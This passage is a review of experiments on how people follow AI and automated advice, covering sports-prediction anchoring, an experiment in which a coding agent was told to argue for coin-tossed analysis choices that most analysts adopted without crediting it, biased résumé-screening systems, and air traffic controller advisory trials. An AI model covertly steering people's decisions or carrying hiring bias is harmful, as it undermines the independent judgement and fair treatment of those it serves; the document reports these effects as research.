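In both medical studies the advice depended on the case, which makes its influence harder to isolate. Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, avoided this problem by showing people a high or a low figure at random. They asked 273 people, many recruited through sports clubs and mailing lists, to estimate the chance that a named team would win its match at the 2024 Olympic Games. The study covered 70 matches in men's football, handball and field hockey, and everyone answered before the tournament in their sport began.

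The researchers worked out a realistic chance for each match from betting odds on who would win the tournament, then made one version that was somewhat too high and another that was somewhat too low. The two differed by about 15 percentage points on average. For each match, a participant saw either one of these versions, labelled "AI" or "expert", or no figure. No AI or expert had supplied the figures.

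People's estimates were 4.75 percentage points higher when they had seen the high figure. This gives an anchoring index of about 0.32, lower than in many laboratory experiments with general knowledge questions. The effect appeared in all three sports. It was 5.9 points among people who rated their expertise lower and 4.1 points among those who rated it higher, although the researchers did not test that difference.

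Attributing the figures to an AI rather than an expert made no significant difference (p = 0.156). The high and low figures moved estimates apart by about 5.4 points when they supposedly came from an AI and by 4.1 points when they supposedly came from an expert. The difference between these effects has a standard error of 0.93, so the AI's effect could have been about 3 points stronger than the expert's or half a point weaker. The experiment therefore gives no sign that people discount a figure because an AI produced it, and they may modestly prefer the AI's figures. Similarly, in the X-ray experiments by van Maanen and colleagues, people accepted advice from an AI and from humans about equally often.

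However, the manipulation was weak. Each participant saw both labels many times, may not have believed them, and had nothing to gain or lose from a prediction. A pathologist who has to defend a report might care more about whether the second opinion came from a colleague or a program.

When the researchers asked at the end which figures had helped, 51% of participants said neither the AI's nor the expert's, 29% said the expert's and 17% said the AI's. Those who said neither had helped still gave estimates 2.7 points higher after a high figure than after a low one. Participants were also more confident after figures labelled as the AI's, by 0.1 on a six-point scale, even though fewer of them called those figures helpful. Asking operators whether an advisory influenced them is therefore not a reliable way to measure its influence.

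A biased suggestion can improve a judgement that is biased the other way. Each figure was deliberately wrong, but the low ones made people's estimates more realistic on average. Without a figure, people overestimated the named team's chances, apparently because they forgot that a match can end in a draw, and their estimates were already about as high as the high figures. After low figures, their estimates averaged about 47.5%, which was closer to the realistic average of about 45% than the estimates they made without help.

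### Suggestions about how to do the work

Operators' decisions often have no single right answer. For example, a controller could solve the same conflict with a turn or a climb. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published an experiment on such choices on 27 October 2026, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*.

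Sixty-one analysts with experience of causal inference, the use of data to work out whether one thing causes another, took part. Fifty worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs, and 11 chose to work without an agent. Their task was to judge an advisory programme for farms in an invented cooperative and recommend whether to expand or stop it. This required four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. For example, they could measure productivity as harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, and calculate the results for every farm in the cooperative or only for those that had enrolled.

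For each choice, the researchers tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour and did not tell the analysts. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it. The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of decisions, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

Because a coin toss decided which option the agent argued for, analysts would have agreed with it about half the time if it had no influence, however strong their own preferences were. Even if every analyst preferred harvest per hectare, for example, the agent would have argued for that option only about half the time. The 86% agreement rate therefore means that, averaged over the four choices, an option was about 72 percentage points more popular when the agent argued for it than when it argued against it (86% compared with 14%).

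Some analysts stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it argued for the option they already preferred. The 6% is a rough estimate of how often people change their minds for other reasons, which the pathology study could not measure. It may be a little low, because people probably waver less when an agent agrees with them than when there is no agent.

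These rates also imply that analysts who had stated a view followed the agent less often than the others did. If the coin made the agent agree with them half the time, their final choice matched the agent's in about 77% of decisions, the average of 94% when it agreed with them and 60% when it did not. Analysts who had not stated a view must therefore have followed it more often than the overall rate of 86%. But analysts were not randomly assigned to state a view, and those who already had an opinion may have known more about the question. The trials of interface changes address whether asking for an opinion first protects people.

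The analysts often did not acknowledge the agent's influence. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% used, in at least one answer, an argument the agent had made earlier, sometimes in almost the same words, but only 15% said that an argument had come from the AI. In the final questionnaire, 52% said the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident as those who did not. The researchers think even experts may find it hard to notice how much they rely on an AI, according to UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases*.

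An analyst who doesn't credit the agent may still have thought about the choice. People often adopt an argument because it convinces them and then forget where they heard it, and a questionnaire about the reasons for a choice may not prompt them to name a source. The sports study offers better evidence that people are unaware of influence, because it included a direct question about whether the figures had helped.

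The agent's suggestions influenced analysts' final recommendations much less than their choices of method. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured a different approach. If the two groups had about 25 analysts each, this difference of 18 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −9 to 45 (p of about 0.2), so it could be due to chance. The researchers attribute the weaker effect to the fact that the recommendation depended mainly on the results of the analysis and a threshold for how effective the programme had to be, which left analysts less room to follow the agent's suggestion.

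Analysts with the agent took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 minutes for those without it. Three of the 50 analysts with the agent made a serious error of method, compared with six of the 11 without it. The agent may have contributed little to these differences, because the analysts who chose to work without one were less experienced on average.

The experiment covered one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers also strengthened the agent's preferences so that they could measure the effect. An agent that mentions an option in passing would presumably have less influence than one told to argue for it.

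### Whether following the suggestion is a bias

Both options in each choice were defensible, and the agent gave honest arguments for the one it favoured. An analyst who hears a good argument for measuring harvest per unit of cost, and has no strong reason to prefer harvest per hectare, does nothing wrong by accepting it. The 86% is therefore not a count of errors, and it is not good evidence of automation bias. The experiment also cannot separate anchoring from persuasion, because the agent stated a preference and argued for it at the same time, so persuasion might account for the whole effect.

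An additional group could separate the effect of the agent's arguments from the effect of its preference. If the agent gave the arguments for both options and then named its preference, any remaining influence would come from the preference itself. Another group could see the preference without any argument, as controllers do when an advisory displays a heading without an explanation.

The random assignment shows that most of these experts would probably have chosen and defended the opposite method if they had been assigned the other way, even if none of them reasoned badly. This is troubling because readers normally take agreement among analysts who work separately as evidence that a result doesn't depend on one person's preferences. If ten analysts agree but all used an agent with the same leaning, their agreement is much weaker evidence. The researchers raise this concern about science,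 public policy and the evaluation of AI safety, where several teams may use the same model.

For an individual operator, the risk is greater when the suggestion is wrong. In experiments from July 2026, Marcoccia, Capraro and Quattrociocchi gave people AI advice chosen because it was wrong. The advice made people less willing to say they did not know the answer. Because accepting the advice was always a mistake, these experiments can show harm in a way the analysts' study cannot.

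These experiments cannot show how often such harm would occur with a system that is usually right, because the researchers selected the mistakes. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the person reasoned badly. If someone has no idea of the answer and believes that the AI is right nine times in ten, it is sensible to give the AI's answer unless a wrong answer is much worse than admitting ignorance. To identify bias, an experimenter would have to control how often the system is right, as in the experiments with numerical advice, and also set a penalty for each kind of mistake.

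In many jobs a wrong answer does much more harm. A pathologist who says she cannot tell whether a sample has enough tumour cells can ask a colleague or request another sample. If a plausible figure on the screen leads her to answer instead, she also loses those checks.

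## Experiments that vary the number and pattern of suggestions

Controllers often receive several proposals at once, so the number of proposals could influence them, as could the content of each one. No published experiment seems to have randomly varied how many interventions an operational advisory proposes for the same traffic, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have varied how many alternatives people see for one decision, which job candidates a system favours, how good a system's first few suggestions are, and whether a system gives advice every time.

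Operators can infer less about how much action is needed from a list of alternatives than from a list of interventions. An operator picks one of three routes suggested for a flight, but if the system suggests turning three aircraft, she could turn all, some or none of them.

### Why a longer list might lead to more action

Suppose a controller accepts the same unnecessary turn more often when it appears in a list of six proposals than in a list of three. There are at least three possible explanations, and how designers should respond depends on which ones apply.

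A controller who sees six proposals may take the number as a sign that the traffic is more dangerous than it looks, which is reasonable if the system usually proposes more turns in worse traffic. We would then expect her to rate the sector as riskier and to watch even the unlisted aircraft more closely. The effect should disappear if she learns that the length of the list is random.

Alternatively, the number of suggestions may set a norm for how much to do. The controller thinks the traffic is no more dangerous than before, but four turns seem moderate next to six. This is the anchoring explanation. Since people anchor even on arbitrary numbers, telling her that the length of the list was random should not remove the effect completely. The norm also applies to the total number of turns, so if one of the listed aircraft left the sector, she might look for another one to turn.

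Finally, a longer list may make disagreement more work. If checking and rejecting a proposal takes ten seconds, rejecting four takes 40 seconds, and a busy controller might accept a few to save time. Saving time would give her no reason to rate the traffic as more dangerous or to turn aircraft that are not on the list. The direction of the effect would also depend on the interface. If proposals expire unless she accepts them, ignoring them is easiest, and a longer list could lead to fewer turns.

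### Seeing one analysis or several

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested whether people rely less on one result when they can see others. They asked each of 48 people who knew some statistics whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether group size affects who wins fights between capuchin monkeys. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses of the same data, with results ranging from positive to negative.

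Participants first stated what they thought the answer was and how wide a range of answers seemed plausible. They then looked at results from an AI agent and answered again with the results hidden. For one question, each participant saw only the analysis with the highest or lowest result. For the other, half the participants saw three analyses (the lowest, middle and highest) and half saw all nine.

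The researchers also asked people to rate three kinds of cognitive load from 1 to 9. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task, extraneous load from the way the material is presented, and germane load is the productive effort people put into understanding it. The table lists the estimated differences, with uncertainty intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Several analyses instead of one | Nine analyses instead of three |
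|---|---|---|
| Weight given to an extreme result | −0.28 (−0.41 to −0.15) | −0.08 (−0.25 to 0.10) |
| Distance from the middle result (standardised units) | −0.95 (−1.78 to −0.10) | −0.45 (−1.66 to 0.77) |
| Width of the plausible range (share of the scale) | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.05) | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.09) |
| Time spent on the results (seconds) | 138 (103 to 173) | 26 (−64 to 115) |
| Intrinsic load | 0.67 (0.24 to 1.09) | 0.35 (−0.56 to 1.24) |
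| Extraneous load | 0.41 (0.01 to 0.80) | 0.11 (−0.77 to 0.97) |
| Germane load | 0.18 (−0.15 to 0.51) | −0.17 (−0.84 to 0.49) |

People who saw several analyses gave less weight to extreme results, and their final judgements were closer to the middle result. They also spent over two minutes longer on the results and found the task harder.

However, participants who saw several analyses differed from those who saw one in the content they were shown as well as the number. Suppose the results run from −3 to 3, with the middle one at 0, and a participant starts at −1. If she sees only the result of 3 and moves halfway towards it, she ends at 1, and her weight of advice is 0.5. If she sees the whole range and settles on 0, she has moved a quarter of the distance to 3, so her weight on that extreme is 0.25. The drop of 0.25 is close to the one in the experiment, but the number of analyses may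 not have caused it, because a single result of 0 would also have drawn her towards the middle. A group that saw only the middle result would have shown how much of the benefit came from seeing several results.

The comparison between three and nine analyses comes closer to isolating the effect of number, because both groups saw the lowest, middle and highest results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of diminishing returns and suggest that a sample of three may be a good compromise. But they had not preregistered this comparison, each group had only 24 people, and every interval includes zero. Going from three analyses to nine might reduce the weight people give an extreme result by almost as much as going from one to several, or it might slightly increase that weight.

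The experiment also offers evidence on whether people use disagreement among suggestions to judge how uncertain a situation is. When nine defensible analyses disagree about whether an effect is positive or negative, people have good reason to be less certain. But the range that participants considered plausible widened by only about 2% of the scale, and it may not have widened at all. Their best guesses changed more clearly. In interviews, some said the results had made them less certain, but others had picked the middle result, looked for the one "correct" analysis or chosen whichever matched what they already believed.

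When the researchers asked what participants would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative, such as another statistical model. Another ten said they would change the model or the variables but didn't say how. An operator can judge an advisory only against alternatives that she sees or thinks of herself. A controller who sees one proposed turn may also think of few alternatives, although she has far more practice at her task than these participants had at theirs.

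### One recommended route or three

*Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) reports an experiment for the Federal Aviation Administration on a task closer to air traffic control. Traffic flow managers decide how to route flights around storms and congestion. The 16 participants were volunteers from the agency's technical centre who had never done this work, so the researchers simplified the task.

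In each scenario, a storm had closed the planned route of five flights, and participants had four minutes to choose one of six alternative routes for each flight. Every route had a score that combined weather, congestion and delay, and participants aimed to find the route with the highest score. To see a route's details, they had to select it and wait three seconds. In most scenarios, a tool recommended either one or three routes for each flight and displayed their details immediately. Participants also had to watch for congestion elsewhere and deal with messages, and the researchers varied how often these tasks came up.

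The researchers also varied the quality of the recommendations. In the reliable version, the best recommended route was the best of all six for four flights and the second best for the fifth. In the unreliable version, it was the second or third best. These rankings were the same whether the tool recommended one route or three, so the two additional recommendations were always worse than the first.

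Overall, the number of recommendations made no detectable difference to participants' scores (p = 0.796). With the reliable tool, however, they scored higher when they got one recommendation than when they got three (p = 0.039). This isn't necessarily an effect of number, because the single recommendation also gave participants more information about which route was best. Someone who followed it without checking would get the best route for four flights out of five, while someone who picked one of the three at random would get, on average, only the second-best route for those flights.

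Woroch and colleagues found that the benefit of a single recommendation depended on the tool's reliability (p = 0.005). They also write that three recommendations were better than one when the tool was unreliable, and suggest that designers offer several in that case, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.264).

The study gives weak evidence about the effort of disagreeing. When the other tasks became more frequent, participants reported more mental demand, time pressure and effort, and these ratings rose more with one recommendation than with three. This does not obviously support Woroch and colleagues' argument that busy operators need a single recommendation because comparing several takes time. Participants who doubted a single recommendation had to look up other routes and wait for each one, whereas three recommendations came with the details needed to compare them. More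 suggestions may therefore make disagreement easier when they are alternatives for the same decision, but harder when each one is a separate intervention to check.

These interactions may be chance findings. Each analysis tested 15 effects, so even if none were real, an average of 0.75 per measure would reach p < 0.05. Participants had to reroute exactly five flights in every scenario, so the experiment could not show whether more recommendations lead operators to intervene more.

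### Seeing a suggestion before exploring alternatives

Whether an operator sees a suggestion before or after thinking about alternatives may also matter. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied flight planning with different tools, one of which suggested a route early, and concluded that the tool's design strongly influenced which options people explored and chose.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared recommendations with continuous support in a study of 32 professional pilots deciding where to divert a flight. Continuous support helps pilots while they are still working towards a decision. It helped them think beyond the limits of the system, and they decided faster when they had it together with recommendations. However, their forward reasoning towards a decision was easy to disrupt.

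Both studies examine how people reach a single decision, so they provide little evidence about lists of interventions. But they suggest that the number of interventions listed might have less influence on a controller who has already formed a view of the traffic. An experiment on list length would therefore need to control when the list appears.

### Skewed recommendations in hiring

A set of recommendations can also have a pattern that no single recommendation reveals. If a system recommends three applicants for interview and all of them are white, each recommendation may still look reasonable on its own.

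In a 2025 hiring experiment, Wilson and colleagues tested how such a skew affects people. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI systems that preferred applicants of a particular race. Participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was only moderate. Without AI, they selected applicants from different groups at equal rates, according to *BiasLab* (2026).

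The 90% figure is a maximum, so the typical rate was presumably lower. But the rates were equal without AI, so it is hard to attribute the skew to the participants' own preferences. The simulated bias was also plausible. *BiasLab* cites an earlier study by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models that screened résumés favoured names associated with white people in 85% of cases.

It is less clear whether participants responded to the pattern itself. A recruiter who accepts most recommendations one by one will produce a shortlist with nearly the same racial make-up as the system's, even if she never notices it. As with aircraft that an advisory never mentions, a better test is how she treats applicants the system has not assessed. If she favoured the same group among them, the pattern would have changed her standard for a good applicant.

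Even that result would fit more than one explanation. The recruiter might treat the pattern as evidence that the system had detected a real difference in quality, or she might have come to see a shortlist with that make-up as normal. Saving effort could explain why she follows recommendations for assessed applicants, since agreeing saves her from reading their résumés closely, but it could not easily explain a preference among applicants the system had not assessed.

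### Early mistakes and the cost of disagreeing

An operator might distrust a system's later suggestions if the first few are wrong, or stop checking them if the first few are right. Beck and colleagues tested this in their experiment on emissions figures. Each participant checked ten figures that supposedly came from an AI. The first three were either all correct or all wrong, and the other seven, four of which were wrong, were the same for everyone.

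The first three figures had no detectable effect on how people treated the other seven, even though the sample was large and one group saw seven wrong figures out of ten while the other saw only four. A sensible person who noticed this difference would trust the system that made seven errors less, so the result is surprising whether we expect people to be biased by first impressions or to learn from experience.

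One possible reason is that many participants did not notice the early mistakes, as nobody told them whether their answers were right. Across the task, people caught about 82% of errors in which the AI had apparently misread a digit, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people may have judged each figure afresh, or may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI. The last explanation has some support, because among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors.

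The result also counts slightly against the norm explanation. If people learn from the first few cases how often it is normal to object, those who started with three wrong figures should have objected more often later, but they did not to any meaningful degree. However, a norm for disagreeing with a system may not work like a norm for how many aircraft to turn.

The same experiment provides the clearest evidence that effort matters. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the correct one. The extra work made people miss more of the AI's errors but also reject fewer correct figures.

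These two changes roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it (p = 0.028), and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on the task. Since four of the seven later figures were wrong and three were right, the change in accuracy is

(3 × fall in wrongful rejections − 4 × rise in missed errors) / 7,

with both rates in percentage points. For accuracy to rise by 2 points, wrongful rejections must have fallen by at least 4.7 points, and by more if people also missed more errors. The extra work therefore made people less willing to object, without making their judgements worse overall. In a job where a missed error costs much more than a needless correction, the same shift would be harmful.

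A bonus for accuracy had no clear effect, but the bonus was small. The top 10% of participants received £0.75, an average of about 7.5 pence per participant. The result is weak evidence about controllers or doctors, who have much stronger reasons to be accurate and much less time.

Beck and colleagues varied the work required for each objection rather than the number of suggestions. A longer advisory could increase the total work of objecting even if each objection took no more work than before. Their experiment makes it plausible that operators would then accept more suggestions, but it doesn't show how many suggestions an advisory would need to have this effect.

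### Advice that is sometimes missing

Researchers can also vary the number of suggestions by having the system give no suggestion on some decisions. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were clearly better than the rest. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

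One group received advice on all eight decisions. The other received it on six, and on the remaining two, chosen at random from the middle of the task, the AI displayed only a message that no advice was available. The researchers compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, where both groups received advice under the same rules. The AI always recommended one of the two good options, so both groups received advice of the same quality.

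The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skill. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, 53.3% accepted the advice if the AI had sometimes given no advice, compared with 38.2% if it had always given advice. Among the others, acceptance was 68.1% with the selective AI and 73.4% with the constant one, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.016). Since the confident participants made up only about a quarter of the sample, the average effect was close to zero.

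Withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance rather than made confident people more receptive. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at cases where these participants had first chosen a poor option. Before the groups were treated differently, acceptance was 56.7% in the constant-advice group and 60.6% in the other. Afterwards it was 41.4% and 67.2%. These figures come from only 182 responses. The decline under constant advice was not quite significant (p = 0.082), but the large gap between the groups afterwards was (p = 0.013).

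The researchers attribute this to the burden of having to keep comparing the advice with one's own judgement. Confident participants rated that burden at 2.1 on a five-point scale with the selective AI and 2.6 with the constant one, while the other participants' ratings were the same in both groups. This fits the effort explanation, though in the finance task the effort made people reject advice, because it was easier to keep the answer they had already given. In the emissions task, it was easier to agree.

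But in the researchers' model, burden accounted for only 2.3 percentage points of the rise in acceptance among confident participants, out of a total difference of about 15. They estimated almost no other effect of abstention, but they assumed that any such effect was the same for confident and less confident people. Because the two groups moved in opposite directions, a shared estimate would be close to zero even if abstention affected each group in other ways. Participants also rated the burden only after they had finished, so people who had accepted the advice may have remembered it as less tiresome.

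Scarcity is another possible explanation. The group with the selective AI had read that it would give advice when its input was likely to help, so they could have taken each recommendation as a sign that they needed help with that decision. Confident participants might then have had more confidence in the recommendations they received, but the researchers found no reliable difference (p = 0.489). They also considered whether constant advice annoyed people by contradicting good answers, since two of the recommendations were to switch from one good option to the other. Confident participants who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later, although there were too few of them to rule out such an effect.

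An operator who accepts a larger share of suggestions does not necessarily carry out more of them. Suppose the rates for confident participants applied to an advisory's proposals. A controller who accepted 38.2% of eight proposals would carry out about 3.1 of them, and one who accepted 53.3% of six would carry out about 3.2. The acceptance rate would be much higher for the shorter list, but the number of aircraft turned would hardly change. At the rates for less confident participants, the number would fall from about 5.9 to 4.1. The effect of shortening a list could therefore depend on how confident the controller is, and an experiment with controllers would have to record both the number of interventions and the share of proposals accepted.

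## Simulator studies of how controllers respond to advisories

In a human-in-the-loop simulation, people operate a working model of a real system, and their decisions change what happens next. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope*, for example, describes a 24-minute session in which the sector held more than fifteen aircraft on average, controllers had up to three conflicts to solve at once, and the automation malfunctioned in the final phase.

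In most online experiments, people judge one item at a time and have no other tasks. Simulator studies add time pressure and competing tasks, and some use professional controllers. Their samples are usually small because control centres can spare few people. Researchers also simplify the traffic, for instance by keeping every aircraft at the same altitude, so that they can compare controllers.

### Replaying controllers' own solutions

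A controller may reject an advisory because she dislikes the solution or because she dislikes taking advice from a machine. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, tried to separate these reasons by giving controllers their own earlier solutions as if software had produced them. Strategic conformance is the match between an advisory's solution and the individual operator's own way of solving the problem.

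Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part, with an average of 2.5 years of experience. Most handled en-route traffic, which is aircraft cruising between airports, and three were finishing their training for it. In the first week they worked through two-minute scenarios without advice. Each scenario contained one conflict that the researchers had designed, hidden among other aircraft. Each of the four basic conflicts came up four times, with the sector rotated and the exit points renamed so that controllers would not recognise it.

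The researchers spent the next two weeks turning the recorded solutions into advisories. In the fourth week the same controllers faced the same conflicts, but this time the system proposed a new heading, a new speed or both for one of the aircraft. Half the advisories were based on the controller's own solutions, and half on those of a colleague who had solved the conflict safely but had chosen a different aircraft, a different type of change or a different direction. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory, and if they rejected it they could solve the conflict their own way. They said afterwards that they had not recognised any of the solutions as their own.

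| Measure | Controller's own solution | Colleague's different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement rating (standard deviations from the mean) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Time to accept | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Time to reject | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The differences in acceptance, agreement and average response time were all statistically significant (p = 0.005, 0.001 and 0.007). Westin highlighted that controllers rejected 25% of the advisories that were based on their own solutions (64 of 256).

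The instructions probably encouraged some of these rejections. The researchers told controllers that an advisory would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and invited them to look for solutions they preferred. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a controller thought the advisory was unsafe.

Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that they did not fully evaluate the advice when time was short, and several controllers said that the interface had "driven" them and made them more reactive under high workload. The busy and quiet scenarios also contained different conflicts, which could explain some of the gap, for example if those in the busy scenarios had fewer attractive solutions.

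The experiment also varied whether an advisory lapsed or the system carried it out when a controller did nothing for 15 seconds. This made no detectable difference, but controllers seldom let the time run out, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea that people accept suggestions to save effort.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, a 2015 follow-up by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, examined three possible reasons for the 25%. Controllers might solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, they might be biased against automated advice, or the display might not have shown them why a solution made sense. Fourteen Swedish controllers took part, five experienced and nine trainees.

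To test their consistency, all 14 controllers solved the same conflict between two aircraft approaching at a right angle four times without advice. Whether a controller counted as consistent depended on how closely two solutions had to match. Only three controllers consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. Seven sent the aircraft they turned, whichever one it was, behind the other in at least three of the four attempts, and four sent it in front that often. Ten of the 14 were consistent in all four attempts by at least one of the four definitions the researchers tried.

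A controller can therefore have a stable style and still be shown a replay of a solution she would not choose today. According to Westin and colleagues, only some of the Shannon replays were copies of a single solution, and the others were averages of several.

Inconsistency alone does not easily explain why controllers rejected 25% of their own solutions. It could if a controller repeated a solution three times in four and accepted only what she would have done anyway. But she would then accept a colleague's contrasting solution at most a quarter of the time, and the Shannon controllers accepted more than half of them, so they must often have been willing to accept solutions they would not have chosen.

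In a test of bias against automation, researchers told five experienced controllers that some advisories came from another controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, so the experiment could not show a difference in acceptance between the two sources. In questionnaires, two controllers said they had accepted advisories without agreeing with them. The controllers also rated the "human" solutions as safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same in both conditions.

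The trainees saw advisories on two versions of a display, one of which showed more about how the aircraft limited each other's options. They found that version easier to understand, but it did not change how many advisories they accepted. They accepted 14 of the 18 advisories that matched their own style (77.8%) and 12 of the 18 that did not (66.7%). Westin and colleagues describe this as replicating the Shannon result, but the difference was only two advisories and was not statistically significant.

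Of the three explanations, inconsistency has the most support. The tests of the other two were too small to rule them out.

### Preferred separation in the MAHALO trials

MAHALO, a European research project, ran one trial in Italy and one in Sweden. It tested conformance separately from transparency, which meant how much the display revealed about the reasoning behind an advisory. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report that 34 controllers took part and analyse data from 32. A summary of the project's guidelines by Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, gives the total as 35 in one place and 36 in another. The controllers had much more experience than those at Shannon, averaging 21 years in Italy and 16.5 in Sweden.

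Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without advice. Four to six weeks later, they met two of these conflicts again, nine times each, while an AI agent handled the routine traffic and proposed a heading change for one aircraft. The advisory came from one of three models:

- a personal model that imitated the individual controller
- a group model that imitated the controllers as a whole
- an optimised model that ignored their preferences and looked for a safe solution with little deviation from the flight path.

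The display showed the proposed heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe directions, or the heading and diagram with a written explanation. The explanation included the target separation, which is the planned distance between the two aircraft at their closest point. Every controller saw all nine combinations of model and display for each conflict.

Besides accepting or rejecting an advisory, controllers could adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude instead. In Sweden they could also reject the advisory and move the other aircraft. The researchers recorded which option controllers chose and how much the separation they achieved differed from the advisory's target.

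If personalisation worked as intended, controllers would have changed the personal advisories least. They did so in the first conflict in Sweden, altering the advised separation by an average of 0.70 nautical miles for personal advisories, 1.45 for group advisories and 2.02 for optimised ones. In the same conflict in Italy, controllers changed the optimised advisories least, by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.52 for group advisories and 1.62 for personal ones. The Italian controllers also rated the optimised advisories as more like their own solutions than the personal advisories modelled on them.

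One reason is that the personal models were weak. The researchers had too little data to train a separate machine-learning model for each controller, so they built the personal models from patterns in six solutions to each conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions. The optimised models also had different target separations in the two countries, with 6.6 and 7.7 miles for the two conflicts in Italy and 10.7 and 10.5 miles in Sweden. Aircraft at similar altitudes in en-route airspace must stay 5 miles apart, so the Swedish version left about twice the required distance.

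Westin and colleagues split the controllers in each trial into two halves by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advisory's target. In the second Italian conflict, with the fullest display, the median controller in the closer half left the advised separation unchanged, while the median in the other half changed it by 2.57 miles. The corresponding figures in Sweden were 1.05 and 3.24 miles. The label "personal" or "optimised" mattered less than whether the advisory kept the aircraft about as far apart as the controller liked.

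The type of display had no consistent effect by itself. More information seemed to help controllers see whether an advisory matched their preference, so they tended to respond more favourably to the half of advisories that were closer to it and less favourably to the other half. A display that explains advisories well may therefore lead controllers to reject more of them, which could be a sign that the explanation worked.

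The evidence for this pattern is suggestive rather than strong. The researchers formed the two halves after noticing that preferences fell into two clusters. Seven measures, three displays and four combinations of country and conflict make 84 possible comparisons. The researchers report 11 as significant, and chance alone would produce about four. One of the 11 contradicted the pattern, with controllers in the farther half agreeing more with the advisory.

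### Advice that informs a decision and advice that triggers it

Controllers at Shannon and in the MAHALO trials chose between several safe solutions. In conflict detection, however, advice can be plainly wrong, because two aircraft either will come too close or will not. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland and colleagues (2023) studied how people use such advice in a simulated conflict detection task when it is right 75% or 95% of the time.

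Like van Maanen and colleagues with the X-ray verdicts, they fitted an evidence-accumulation model, but theirs distinguishes two ways of using an aid. In the first, people treat the aid as an advisor. They still decide on evidence from the traffic, and the advice only changes how that evidence builds up. In the second, the advice itself counts as evidence and can push a response towards its threshold almost regardless of what the traffic shows.

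This matters when the aid is wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose two aircraft will pass safely. Evidence for "no conflict" builds up at 8 units a second, evidence for "conflict" builds up at 4, and each response has a threshold of 10. Without advice, the operator correctly answers "no conflict" after 1.25 seconds. Now suppose the aid wrongly reports a conflict. If she uses the aid as an advisor, its report might slow the evidence for "no conflict" to 5 units a second. She would still answer correctly, but after 2 seconds. If the report instead adds 7 units a second to the evidence for "conflict", that response reaches its threshold after about 0.9 seconds, and she answers incorrectly.

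Participants made fewer errors than people without an aid when the advice was right, and more when it was wrong. When they answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took longer than in comparable decisions without an aid. The Shannon controllers were also slower to reject advisories than to accept them, which suggests that disagreeing takes extra time even for professionals.

The less reliable aid had a smaller effect on choices and response times, and participants trusted it less. According to the model, they used it mainly as an advisor. With the more reliable aid, they treated the advice as direct evidence, and the people who did this most tended to trust the aid most. Much of this adjustment may have been sensible. Someone who detects conflicts correctly 85% of the time gains by relying heavily on an aid that is right 95% of the time, although she will repeat some of its mistakes.

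Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, tested whether people notice when an aid fails. Some of their 192 participants had a system that highlighted conflicts and near-misses and left them to decide what to do. Others had a system that went beyond advice and resolved conflicts without waiting for approval. The rest had both. In a similar experiment, reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, the system that resolved conflicts instructed one of the aircraft to climb 1,000 feet and recorded this in an event log.

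The automation failed once for each participant. The comparison group had only a system that resolved conflicts, which missed one. People who also had working highlighting noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner, and 8 percentage points fewer of them missed the conflict. When the highlighting failed at the same time, 15 points more people missed the conflict than in the comparison group. People who had only highlighting and had to resolve every conflict themselves did worst. When their highlighting failed, 42 points more of them missed the conflict than in the comparison group.

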